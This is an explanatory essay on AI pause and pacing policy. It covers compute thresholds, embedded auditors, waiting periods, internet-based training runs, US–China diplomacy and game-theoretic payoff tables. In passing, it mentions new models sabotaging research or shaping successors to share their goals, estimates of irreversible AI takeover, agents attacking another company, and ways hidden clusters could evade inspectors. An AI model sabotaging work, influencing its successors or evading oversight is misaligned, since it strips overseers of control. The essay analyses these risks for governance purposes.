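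Open developers also depend on one another's published methods. One design change in Kimi K3, for instance, built on academic work. Under the draft, the academics probably could not have published that work, and Moonshot probably could not have used it. A strictly open-source developer such as the Allen Institute publishes its training code with every model, so it would have to check that code for restricted ideas before each release. In runs that need approval, developers could use only techniques on an official list, so even a technique nobody had prohibited would have to wait until it was added.

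A research ban would hold labs back more with each year it lasted. If methods improved threefold a year, a lab limited to 10²⁴ FLOP could after two years train a model that would take 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today. Under a completely effective ban, the lab would still be making today's models.

Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research, but they argue that if training kept getting cheaper, governments would eventually have to monitor home computers. By that argument, the research ban would spare hobbyists more intrusive inspections later. But it would also stop much of open researchers' current work, and some of them might prefer the inspections.

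A ban on publication would also face legal challenges in the United States. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court ruled on whether the ban violated freedom of speech. The government also restricted cryptography as a military technology until 1996. Scher and colleagues cite both as precedents, but neither settles whether the government could forbid a paper on efficient training.

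Enforcement would also involve researchers. American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked on restricted topics or now worked on related ones, track where they were employed, and place auditors in organisations they considered risky. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the leading conferences. Tens of millions of people may have basic technical knowledge of AI. Officials might manage to track the company staff, but many open developers belong only to the two larger groups. Scher and colleagues admit that a few people with common hardware could be hard to detect.

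### Auditors inside a few companies

The AI Futures Project proposed a narrower approach in August 2026. Its rules would apply only to frontier companies, and outside auditors with the same access as a privileged employee would check compliance. They could see how a company used its chips, and no one would have to inspect universities.

The first check is on how the company divides its compute. Suppose the leader with 500,000 chips from the previous section must use 70% of them (350,000) to serve outside customers and 25% (125,000) for published safety research. It can use the remaining 25,000 to make models more capable. In a year, those chips can perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, three times California's threshold. The company would have far less compute for experiments but could still train frontier models, so these shares would slow development without pausing it.

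An auditor has to know whether the 350,000 chips are serving customers, because the company might pay an outside firm to generate training data with its models and then buy the data back. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid frontier companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' conversations. Small firms that sell such data would lose their largest customers, though they could still supply everyone else.

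The safety share has a different problem, because research that makes a model easier to control often makes it more useful too. The company would publish the results and nearly all the code from that compute. Competitors could then use whatever made its models better, so it would have little reason to spend the safety share on improving its products. Auditors therefore would not have to separate safety research from capability research. The company could keep some details secret with the auditors' permission, since researchers might otherwise avoid experiments that revealed how its best models work. The AI Futures Project suggests starting the share at 5% and raising it to 25% if the research turns out to help safety more than capability.

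Another of the project's options would let companies use a model in AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This limit would matter more as AI took over more of the research. It would also delay when a new model could sabotage the work or shape its successor to share its goals. Auditors would have to decide which tasks count as AI research, and a company may use the same model to repair both its billing software and its training code.

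This rule could leave the largest companies with worse tools than their smaller competitors. Open-weight models trail closed ones by roughly four to seven months, so a start-up outside the rule could use an open model more capable than anything a frontier company was allowed to use for the same work. The start-up could also rent the frontier company's newest model on the day it went on sale. The AI Futures Project considers it an advantage that the public would get new models before the company's own researchers, because society would have more time to respond, but some of the people who got that early access would also be training models.

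Under the project's preferred long-term option, assessors would estimate the risk each company creates and hold it below a limit, for example a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month. A company that became safer could then go faster. But such estimates are subjective, and a government could use them to punish a company it disliked. A fixed share of compute is cruder but harder to abuse in that way.

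### Waiting periods

Amodei's proposed 60-to-90-day waiting period works like a shorter version of the nine-month rule. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and may lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei argues that even this wait is enough to stop a new model from starting work on its successor immediately.

The effect of a wait depends on how fast AI development has become. Suppose a company needs 180 days of a new model's help to build the next one. Anthropic's 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 194 days, and Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen it to between 240 and 270. In practice the delay would be smaller, because older models could do some of the work. If the company needed only 30 days of help, the cycle would grow to 44 days under Anthropic's rule and to between 90 and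 120 under Amodei's proposal, which would slow development by a factor of three or four.

That is why Amodei presents it as protection against recursive self-improvement, which has not happened yet. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and agreed in October to assess Anthropic, found that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. At that stage, a 14-day wait makes little difference, good or bad.

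Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators of the kind Amodei proposed. In the September essay quoted by The Indian Express, he wrote that they would check training methods as well as finished models, "at the level of nuts and bolts". Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compares them to bank examiners who work on site. These evaluators could enforce a waiting period, which outsiders could hardly verify.

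Such an auditor would almost never examine a small developer. Anthropic's June 2026 framework covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Those companies would have to hire at least one independent evaluator. The compute threshold is low, but the financial tests exempt nearly all the developers it would otherwise cover.

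Like the size tests discussed earlier, the rules exempt some developers who could be dangerous. They would not require audits of a start-up with no revenue that spent $800 million a year on research, or of companies in countries that had not adopted the rules.

### Training in several places

Both approaches depend on someone being able to find the training run or the company behind it. Until recently, that was a fairly safe assumption because a large run needed one building full of chips. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that the chips exchange updates several times a second as the weights change, so distance and slow connections delay training. Newer methods let groups of chips work separately for longer and exchange much less data.

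*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between large companies connecting their own data centres and communities pooling machines over the internet. Companies have a reason to connect their sites because few places can supply several gigawatts of electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but expects companies to build bigger single sites first.

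Both forms of enforcement would reach a run of that kind. Each site would use over 800 megawatts on average and could hold hundreds of thousands of chips, so it would be very hard to hide. Auditors inside the company would see a single project however many buildings it occupied.

Small scattered clusters are a much more serious problem for chip accounting. By the calculation above, sixteen H100s can perform about 2 × 10²³ operations in a year. Five such clusters, each small enough to escape registration, could together reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ in a year with about $2.5 million of chips. About 500 clusters could reach 10²⁶. This would be illegal because the draft treats chips that work together as a single cluster, but inspectors would still have to discover that chips in five separate rooms were training one model. The draft therefore also restricts research on decentralised training,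 though much of that research is already public.

### Training over the internet

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a pretraining run by separate participants over the internet, which the researchers believed in March 2026 was the largest of its kind. Anyone with suitable hardware could join or leave. The next table compares the run with two earlier projects that admitted only approved participants. The FLOP totals come from the usual formula, and the scores are for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing would earn 25%.

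| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Estimated FLOP | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% |

Covenant-72B used about half the compute that the MIRI draft would allow, a twentieth of the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and less than 1% of California's threshold of 10²⁶.

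To reduce communication, each participant trained its own copy of the model for 30 steps before sharing anything. It then sent only the largest 1 in 64 of its changes, rounded to a few possible values, and added most of what it had left out to the next update. This compression shrank each update from 288 gigabytes to about 2. Software tested whether the updates improved the model and filtered out updates from participants who copied others or did poor work.

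Covenant-72B's training seems to have wasted little compute. The model slightly outscored Meta's Llama 2 70B on MMLU, despite training on little more than half as many tokens, though it did worse on some other tests. Lidin and colleagues caution that the two models used different data and methods, so better data may account for Covenant-72B's good scores. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, so a model that matches it in 2026 is still far from the frontier.

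INTELLECT-1 finished in late 2024, and Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute about sixteen months later. If growth continued at that pace, internet runs would pass the higher thresholds of 10²⁵ FLOP in early 2028 and 10²⁶ in the second half of 2029. But two runs are a poor basis for a forecast, and training over the internet would become awkward long before then.

Covenant-72B's published settings imply that it had no more than about 25 active participants on average, each with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Doing 10²⁶ operations in three months would take around 1,800 participants with the same equipment. In Covenant's design, each participant downloads everyone else's updates. With 25 participants, that is about 50 gigabytes per round, which takes six or seven minutes at a gigabit a second. With 1,800, it would be 3.5 terabytes and take nearly eight hours, for only about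 twelve minutes of training per round. The organisers could have a central computer combine the updates first, but that computer would be an obvious target for inspectors.

None of this hardware was like a hobbyist's computer. Eight B200s have more speed and memory than sixteen H100s, so every participant in Covenant-72B would have needed to register under the MIRI draft. Home computers have achieved much less. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) mentions a run that volunteers finished in 22 days on consumer hardware and that would have taken over three months on a server with eight V100 chips. Even at full speed, that server would perform less than 10²² FLOP in three months.

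Memory is the main obstacle to training large models on volunteers' computers. Training a 72-billion-parameter model by standard methods takes over 1,100 gigabytes, and a good gaming card has 24 or 32. Volunteers can divide the model among their machines, but they have to exchange data constantly. *Unextractable Protocol Models* reports a public run of this kind with a 7.5-billion-parameter model. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) proposes breaking training into tasks that consumer hardware can do locally, and argues that networks of small participants could then train capable models without large data centres. If that worked at scale, counting big clusters would no longer be enough to tell who was training what.

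*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that frontier runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling. It also cites a sceptic, Mueller, who thinks governing AI compute would require total control over distributed computing, which he considers unrealistic. He may be right about small models. But to enforce a pause at 10²⁶ FLOP, inspectors would currently be looking for the equivalent of thousands of data-centre chips, which are still expensive and conspicuous.

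A volunteer run has no single company in which to place auditors. But these runs are less decentralised than they sound. Covenant AI organised this one, and all the participants exchanged their updates through Cloudflare's storage service. A government could apply a compute limit to the organiser of a run, regardless of its revenue, and order the storage company to stop serving the run. The organisers might move to another service, but they would lose time and perhaps participants. Someone who lends a server for a few weeks can't easily know how much compute the whole project will use, so a law that punished lenders would mostly deter people from joining legal runs.

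## Who has to agree, and what an exemption for open models does to agreement

None of these rules works unless governments are willing to enforce it. The number of governments that must agree to a pause depends on its compute threshold. Most of the developers that could soon pass 10²⁶ FLOP are American or Chinese. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs only about $1 million, so a pause at that level would also need the agreement of Switzerland and any other state with a well-funded university or start-up.

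### What each party has said

The leading American companies have come closest to agreeing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Altman discussed the need for pacing with White House officials and that OpenAI helped shape the wording of the employees' July statement. But the companies support pacing rather than a pause, and their support depends on what their rivals do. Amodei argues in his September essay that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead China, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead.

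President Trump has rejected even that. He said in September that the United States was leading China, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier*. His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to pass a pause over Trump's veto. His party lost the midterm elections in November, but the defeat strengthened calls for tougher measures against China, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

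China's government dismissed the September calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had written that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world, which gave China something to object to. Two weeks later, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI but that China was willing to talk to the United States, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). In November, President Xi Jinping called on the two countries to guard against safety risks together and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China has criticised pacing as a way to preserve the American lead, but in these statements it neither accepts nor rules out a limit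 that would bind both countries.

Other states with their own labs might resist too. France and Germany wanted a higher EU reporting threshold to protect their companies, so they would probably dislike a ban set anywhere near that threshold. The United Arab Emirates would have to accept that Bellamy's institute, which it backs, could never overtake the leaders.

### The US–China dialogue

The two governments held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in September. A Chinese Commerce Ministry briefing, reproduced in 华尔街见闻's *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果* (2026), says Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led it. The two sides agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to meet again by the end of November.

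In announcements quoted by *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council called them the "AI Dialogue". The difference is mostly due to Trump, who dislikes the term "AI" and uses "super intelligence" for all AI. But the Sanders–Casar bill uses almost the same term for systems it would ban, so negotiators would have to define the term before they could limit anything.

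On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and, by Bessent's account, agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Officials scheduled the second dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網.

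The announced results are therefore an incident channel and a principle about military use. Neither limits training, but a pause would need something like the channel so that each side could ask the other about a suspicious event.

### A payoff table for two developers

Axios describes the competition between labs as a prisoner's dilemma. In the table below, developers A and B each choose whether to pause. The numbers are invented, higher is better, and A's payoff comes first.

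| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. A does better by continuing in both cases, and so does B. They therefore both continue and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by pausing. A law that imposed a penalty of more than 1 for continuing would make pausing the better choice for both.

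The table assumes that each developer would most like to win the race alone. Some people in the industry see it differently. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee who signed the July statement, compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". A developer who agreed with him might value continuing alone at only 2. It would then want to pause if its rival paused and continue if its rival continued. If it thinks its rival will pause with probability q, pausing is worth 3q on average and continuing is worth

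2q + (1 − q) = q + 1.

Pausing is better for this developer when q is above one half, so it needs reliable evidence that its rival will stop and may not need a penalty.

### Adding an exemption for open release

Now suppose a law imposes a penalty of 2 for training above the limit but exempts developers who publish their weights. A earns its money by selling access to closed models, so it would also lose 2 by publishing. B already publishes its models, so it loses nothing.

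| | B pauses | B trains and publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A trains and publishes** | 2, 0 | −1, 1 |

B does better to publish, whatever A does. A does better to pause, and breaking the law would lower its payoff as much as publishing would. So A pauses, B trains the new frontier model, and A's payoff is 0.

A would get 1 with no law, so it has good reason to oppose the law with the exemption. Without the exemption, the law would give A 3, and A would have good reason to agree. B prefers the exemption, which gives it 4, but it would still gain from a law without one, which would give it 3 instead of the 1 it gets from an unrestricted race.

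In practice, A could download B's model and sell access to it, so A would lose less by pausing. A would prefer the law with the exemption to no law only if doing this were worth more than 1.

The exemption could also tempt A to escape the limit by publishing. If publishing reduced A's payoff by only half a point, A would get 3.5 if B paused and 0.5 if B also published. In either case A would do better than by pausing, so both developers would train above the limit. A company could lose less by publishing if it used a new model privately for six months and released the weights only when a better one was ready. Legislators could prevent this by setting a deadline for publication, but a company such as Nvidia, which earns its money from chips, might be happy to publish immediately.

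### Coordinated pausing

In 2023, *Coordinated pausing* proposed an early scheme for a joint pause that ruled out open release at the frontier. Alaga and Schuett, who wrote the paper, both worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. Under their scheme, developers would keep training until a model failed tests for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to develop biological weapons. The developer would then stop training and deploying that model and any similar ones, and other developers would do the same once told. They could resume only after the danger had been analysed, safeguards were in place and agreed safety thresholds had been met.

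Developers would also have to restrict access to similar models already in use. They cannot do this once they have published a model's weights, so Alaga and Schuett say that participants should not open-source frontier models. They add that the vast majority of models are not at the frontier and that publishing those models is often valuable.

They describe four versions of the scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree with one another to pause, or hire a common auditor and promise to stop if any model failed its tests. Or the law could require them to test and pause. A common auditor might ease the antitrust problems of direct agreements. But unless developers accepted outside monitoring, the voluntary version would rely on their goodwill, and public pressure might be too weak to change the payoffs in the first table.

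Alaga and Schuett don't define two important things: how bad a test result has to be and which other models count as similar. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that labs should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The survey statement did not cover pausing because a rival's model had failed, which is a much harder promise to keep.

### The companies' own pauses in 2026

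In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Without an agreement requiring it to, the company kept Mythos Preview out of general release but gave selected organisations access for defensive work. Under the 2023 scheme, capabilities like these might have obliged rivals to pause similar models as well.

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Axios reported that Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training. In August, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks in the autumn, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

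The companies chose to give up some time, but they also chose when to stop and for how long, and their pauses didn't oblige anyone else to stop. Six weeks is only about a fifth of a seven-month lead. Anthropic was also well placed to wait, because its Fable 5.2 ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index in November. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* gives it a score of 65, compared with 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model. Such a delay doesn't show that a company would stop for a year, or stop while it was behind.

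### Would an exemption win support?

An exemption could still make an agreement easier if it won over enough opponents. Open developers fought SB 1047 but got most of what they wanted in SB 53, which became law. Countries whose researchers depend on open models might also be more willing to sign a treaty that exempted them. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026) that losing Chinese open models would devastate start-ups and research institutions around the world that use them as an alternative to Silicon Valley.

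Negotiators could win most of this support without an unlimited exemption. If a limit applied only at the frontier, a Brazilian university that adapts open models for local hospitals, for example, could keep every model it already uses. It could also expect better ones for perhaps another year, until open developers reached that limit. An exemption with no upper limit would add only models more capable than any that exist now, and would mainly benefit the few developers able to train them.

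Gaining those developers' support would mean losing the closed companies' consent. A pause could work without Brazil's signature if Brazil had few advanced chips, but not without the United States. Exempting open models below the limit therefore makes agreement easier, while exempting those above it probably makes agreement harder.

A state that depends on Chinese models should also worry that China could withhold them. In October China's Commerce Ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. Ding and Anderson write in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the draft could also restrict the overseas deployment of language models that officials consider "world-leading". Exempting open models from a pause would not prevent such restrictions. To win the support of states like Brazil, negotiators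 could offer a promise not to restrict exports of models below the limit.

### Why Chinese companies publish their weights

Publishing weights has helped Chinese companies compete with richer American ones. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that the Chinese models are cheaper than closed American ones and that customers can run them on their own machines. This helps a company that is short of chips, because foreign customers supply the hardware, and it reassures customers who don't want to send their data to China.

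The Chinese government has encouraged openness in AI, but with conditions. In July Xi called for openness and sharing, and Webster notes that his next point was about security and control. Webster concludes that China has not yet settled how to balance the two, though some observers took Xi's call as a decision to support open weights whatever the risks.

Since then, several companies have become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced their latest models' hacking abilities. In December DeepSeek announced that it might stop publishing models that are at or beyond the frontier in a dangerous area unless its analysis showed a margin of safety. The Bulgarian report *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* lists these areas as cybercrime, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation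 and loss of human control.

DeepSeek's policy resembles the release test that Amodei proposed in July, except that DeepSeek would judge its own models and set its red lines mainly by expert opinion. The same report cites a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety test results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, so outsiders have had little to check so far. All these measures apply only to what companies release, so a company could follow them and keep training more capable models.

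### What a common ceiling would cost them

A ceiling at the level of the best American model would prevent Chinese companies from overtaking the leaders. Once they reached it, they could no longer publish more capable models, though they could still compete on price.

In return, American companies could not move further ahead. That protection may be worth more to China now than it was in the summer. Tom's Hardware estimates that Chinese models, now three to six months behind, could fall about nine months behind as the United States restricts access to chips and American companies block distillation. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from renting data centres abroad, and another 7% from smuggled chips. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that without overseas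 computing power, the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

A Chinese company that expected to fall further behind might welcome a ceiling on training compute that it could reach. The United States would give up more, because its companies would lose their lead. A ceiling at 10²⁴ FLOP would be far less attractive to China, because Moonshot had already passed that level with Kimi K2.

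### One country, several allies, or both rivals

The three main versions of a pause differ in which open developers they can stop.

| Version | Open developers it binds | Open models from outside |
|---|---|---|
| United States only | American ones, such as Meta and Arcee | Chinese and European models can pass the limit |
| United States and its allies | Also European and Canadian ones, such as Mistral and Cohere | Chinese models can pass it, though chip controls may delay them |
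| United States and China | Most of the strongest | Models from other states can pass it if their developers get enough chips |

Under an American pause, a start-up in California could download a Chinese model that no American company was allowed to match. The US government might then restrict the use of such models, which would hurt the ten-person lab more than the pause itself would.

The AI Futures Project would adjust an American slowdown to what China does. In an illustrative calculation, it puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% if development continues at full speed, and at about 40% if American companies go as slowly as they can while staying ahead of China. The United States could slow down further if China adopted similar rules, or relax its limit if China sped up. A strong open model from China could therefore lead the United States to loosen its rules for American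 companies with closed models.

Allies could do more than pause their own developers' work, because Chinese companies rent data centres abroad. An American rule that took effect on 19 November covers some overseas operators that supply large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. VOA reports that some operators already supplying it must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. If host governments helped enforce the rule, they could delay Chinese open models without China's consent, which would let the allies pause for longer. But Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and DeepSeek are working with Huawei to train on Chinese chips, so the delay may not last.

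These controls could also make a treaty with China harder to reach. China's Commerce Ministry has said the new rules violate an understanding between the two presidents and has warned of countermeasures.

Many Americans want a bigger lead over China before they slow down. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, reports hearing this repeatedly on a trip to Washington, but nobody there could say how big the lead should be. Qian argues that fear of China has little to do with measured capabilities, so no lead would ever feel safe. A few conversations can't prove that, but Qian does identify a weakness in Amodei's plan. If Amodei doesn't say how large a lead would be enough, politicians can always postpone a slowdown by asking for a larger one. Politicians could avoid this by agreeing in advance on a measure and a number. For example, pacing could begin when American models lead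 by nine months and end if the lead falls below three.

A limit agreed between the US and China would directly bind most of the strongest open developers. Companies might move to a country that hadn't signed, but they would still need chips, and American or Chinese companies design most of them. The two governments could block chip sales to anyone who planned to exceed the limit.

### Checking a rival state

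Each government would have to know that the other had stopped. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union used satellites to count each other's missiles. Under a 1987 treaty, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. Satellites can find large data centres too, and inspectors could count chips as they leave a factory.

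Existing chips are harder to count, and a small error could hide a large training run. Suppose a country has the equivalent of a million H100s and its rival fails to find 7% of them, the share that the Institute for Progress expected China to get from smuggling. At the earlier estimate of 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations per chip per day, the 70,000 missing chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about six weeks if their owner could connect them. Inspectors would also have to search third countries, because Chinese companies rent chips there.

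Checking what the declared chips are doing is also harder between rivals. Inspectors who rerun a sample of jobs may see code and data that the other state considers secret. Checks built into the chips could expose less of this, but they are still years away. Researchers have not yet shown that either method would work on a large data centre owned by a hostile government trying to deceive inspectors.

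Open models would be easier to check in one respect, because anyone can download and test them. If the developer also reports a model's size and training data, a rival can estimate the compute used to train it. Outsiders have no such evidence about a closed model that a company uses only internally. But a state could publish a model below the limit while secretly training one above it, so inspectors would still need access to the data centres.
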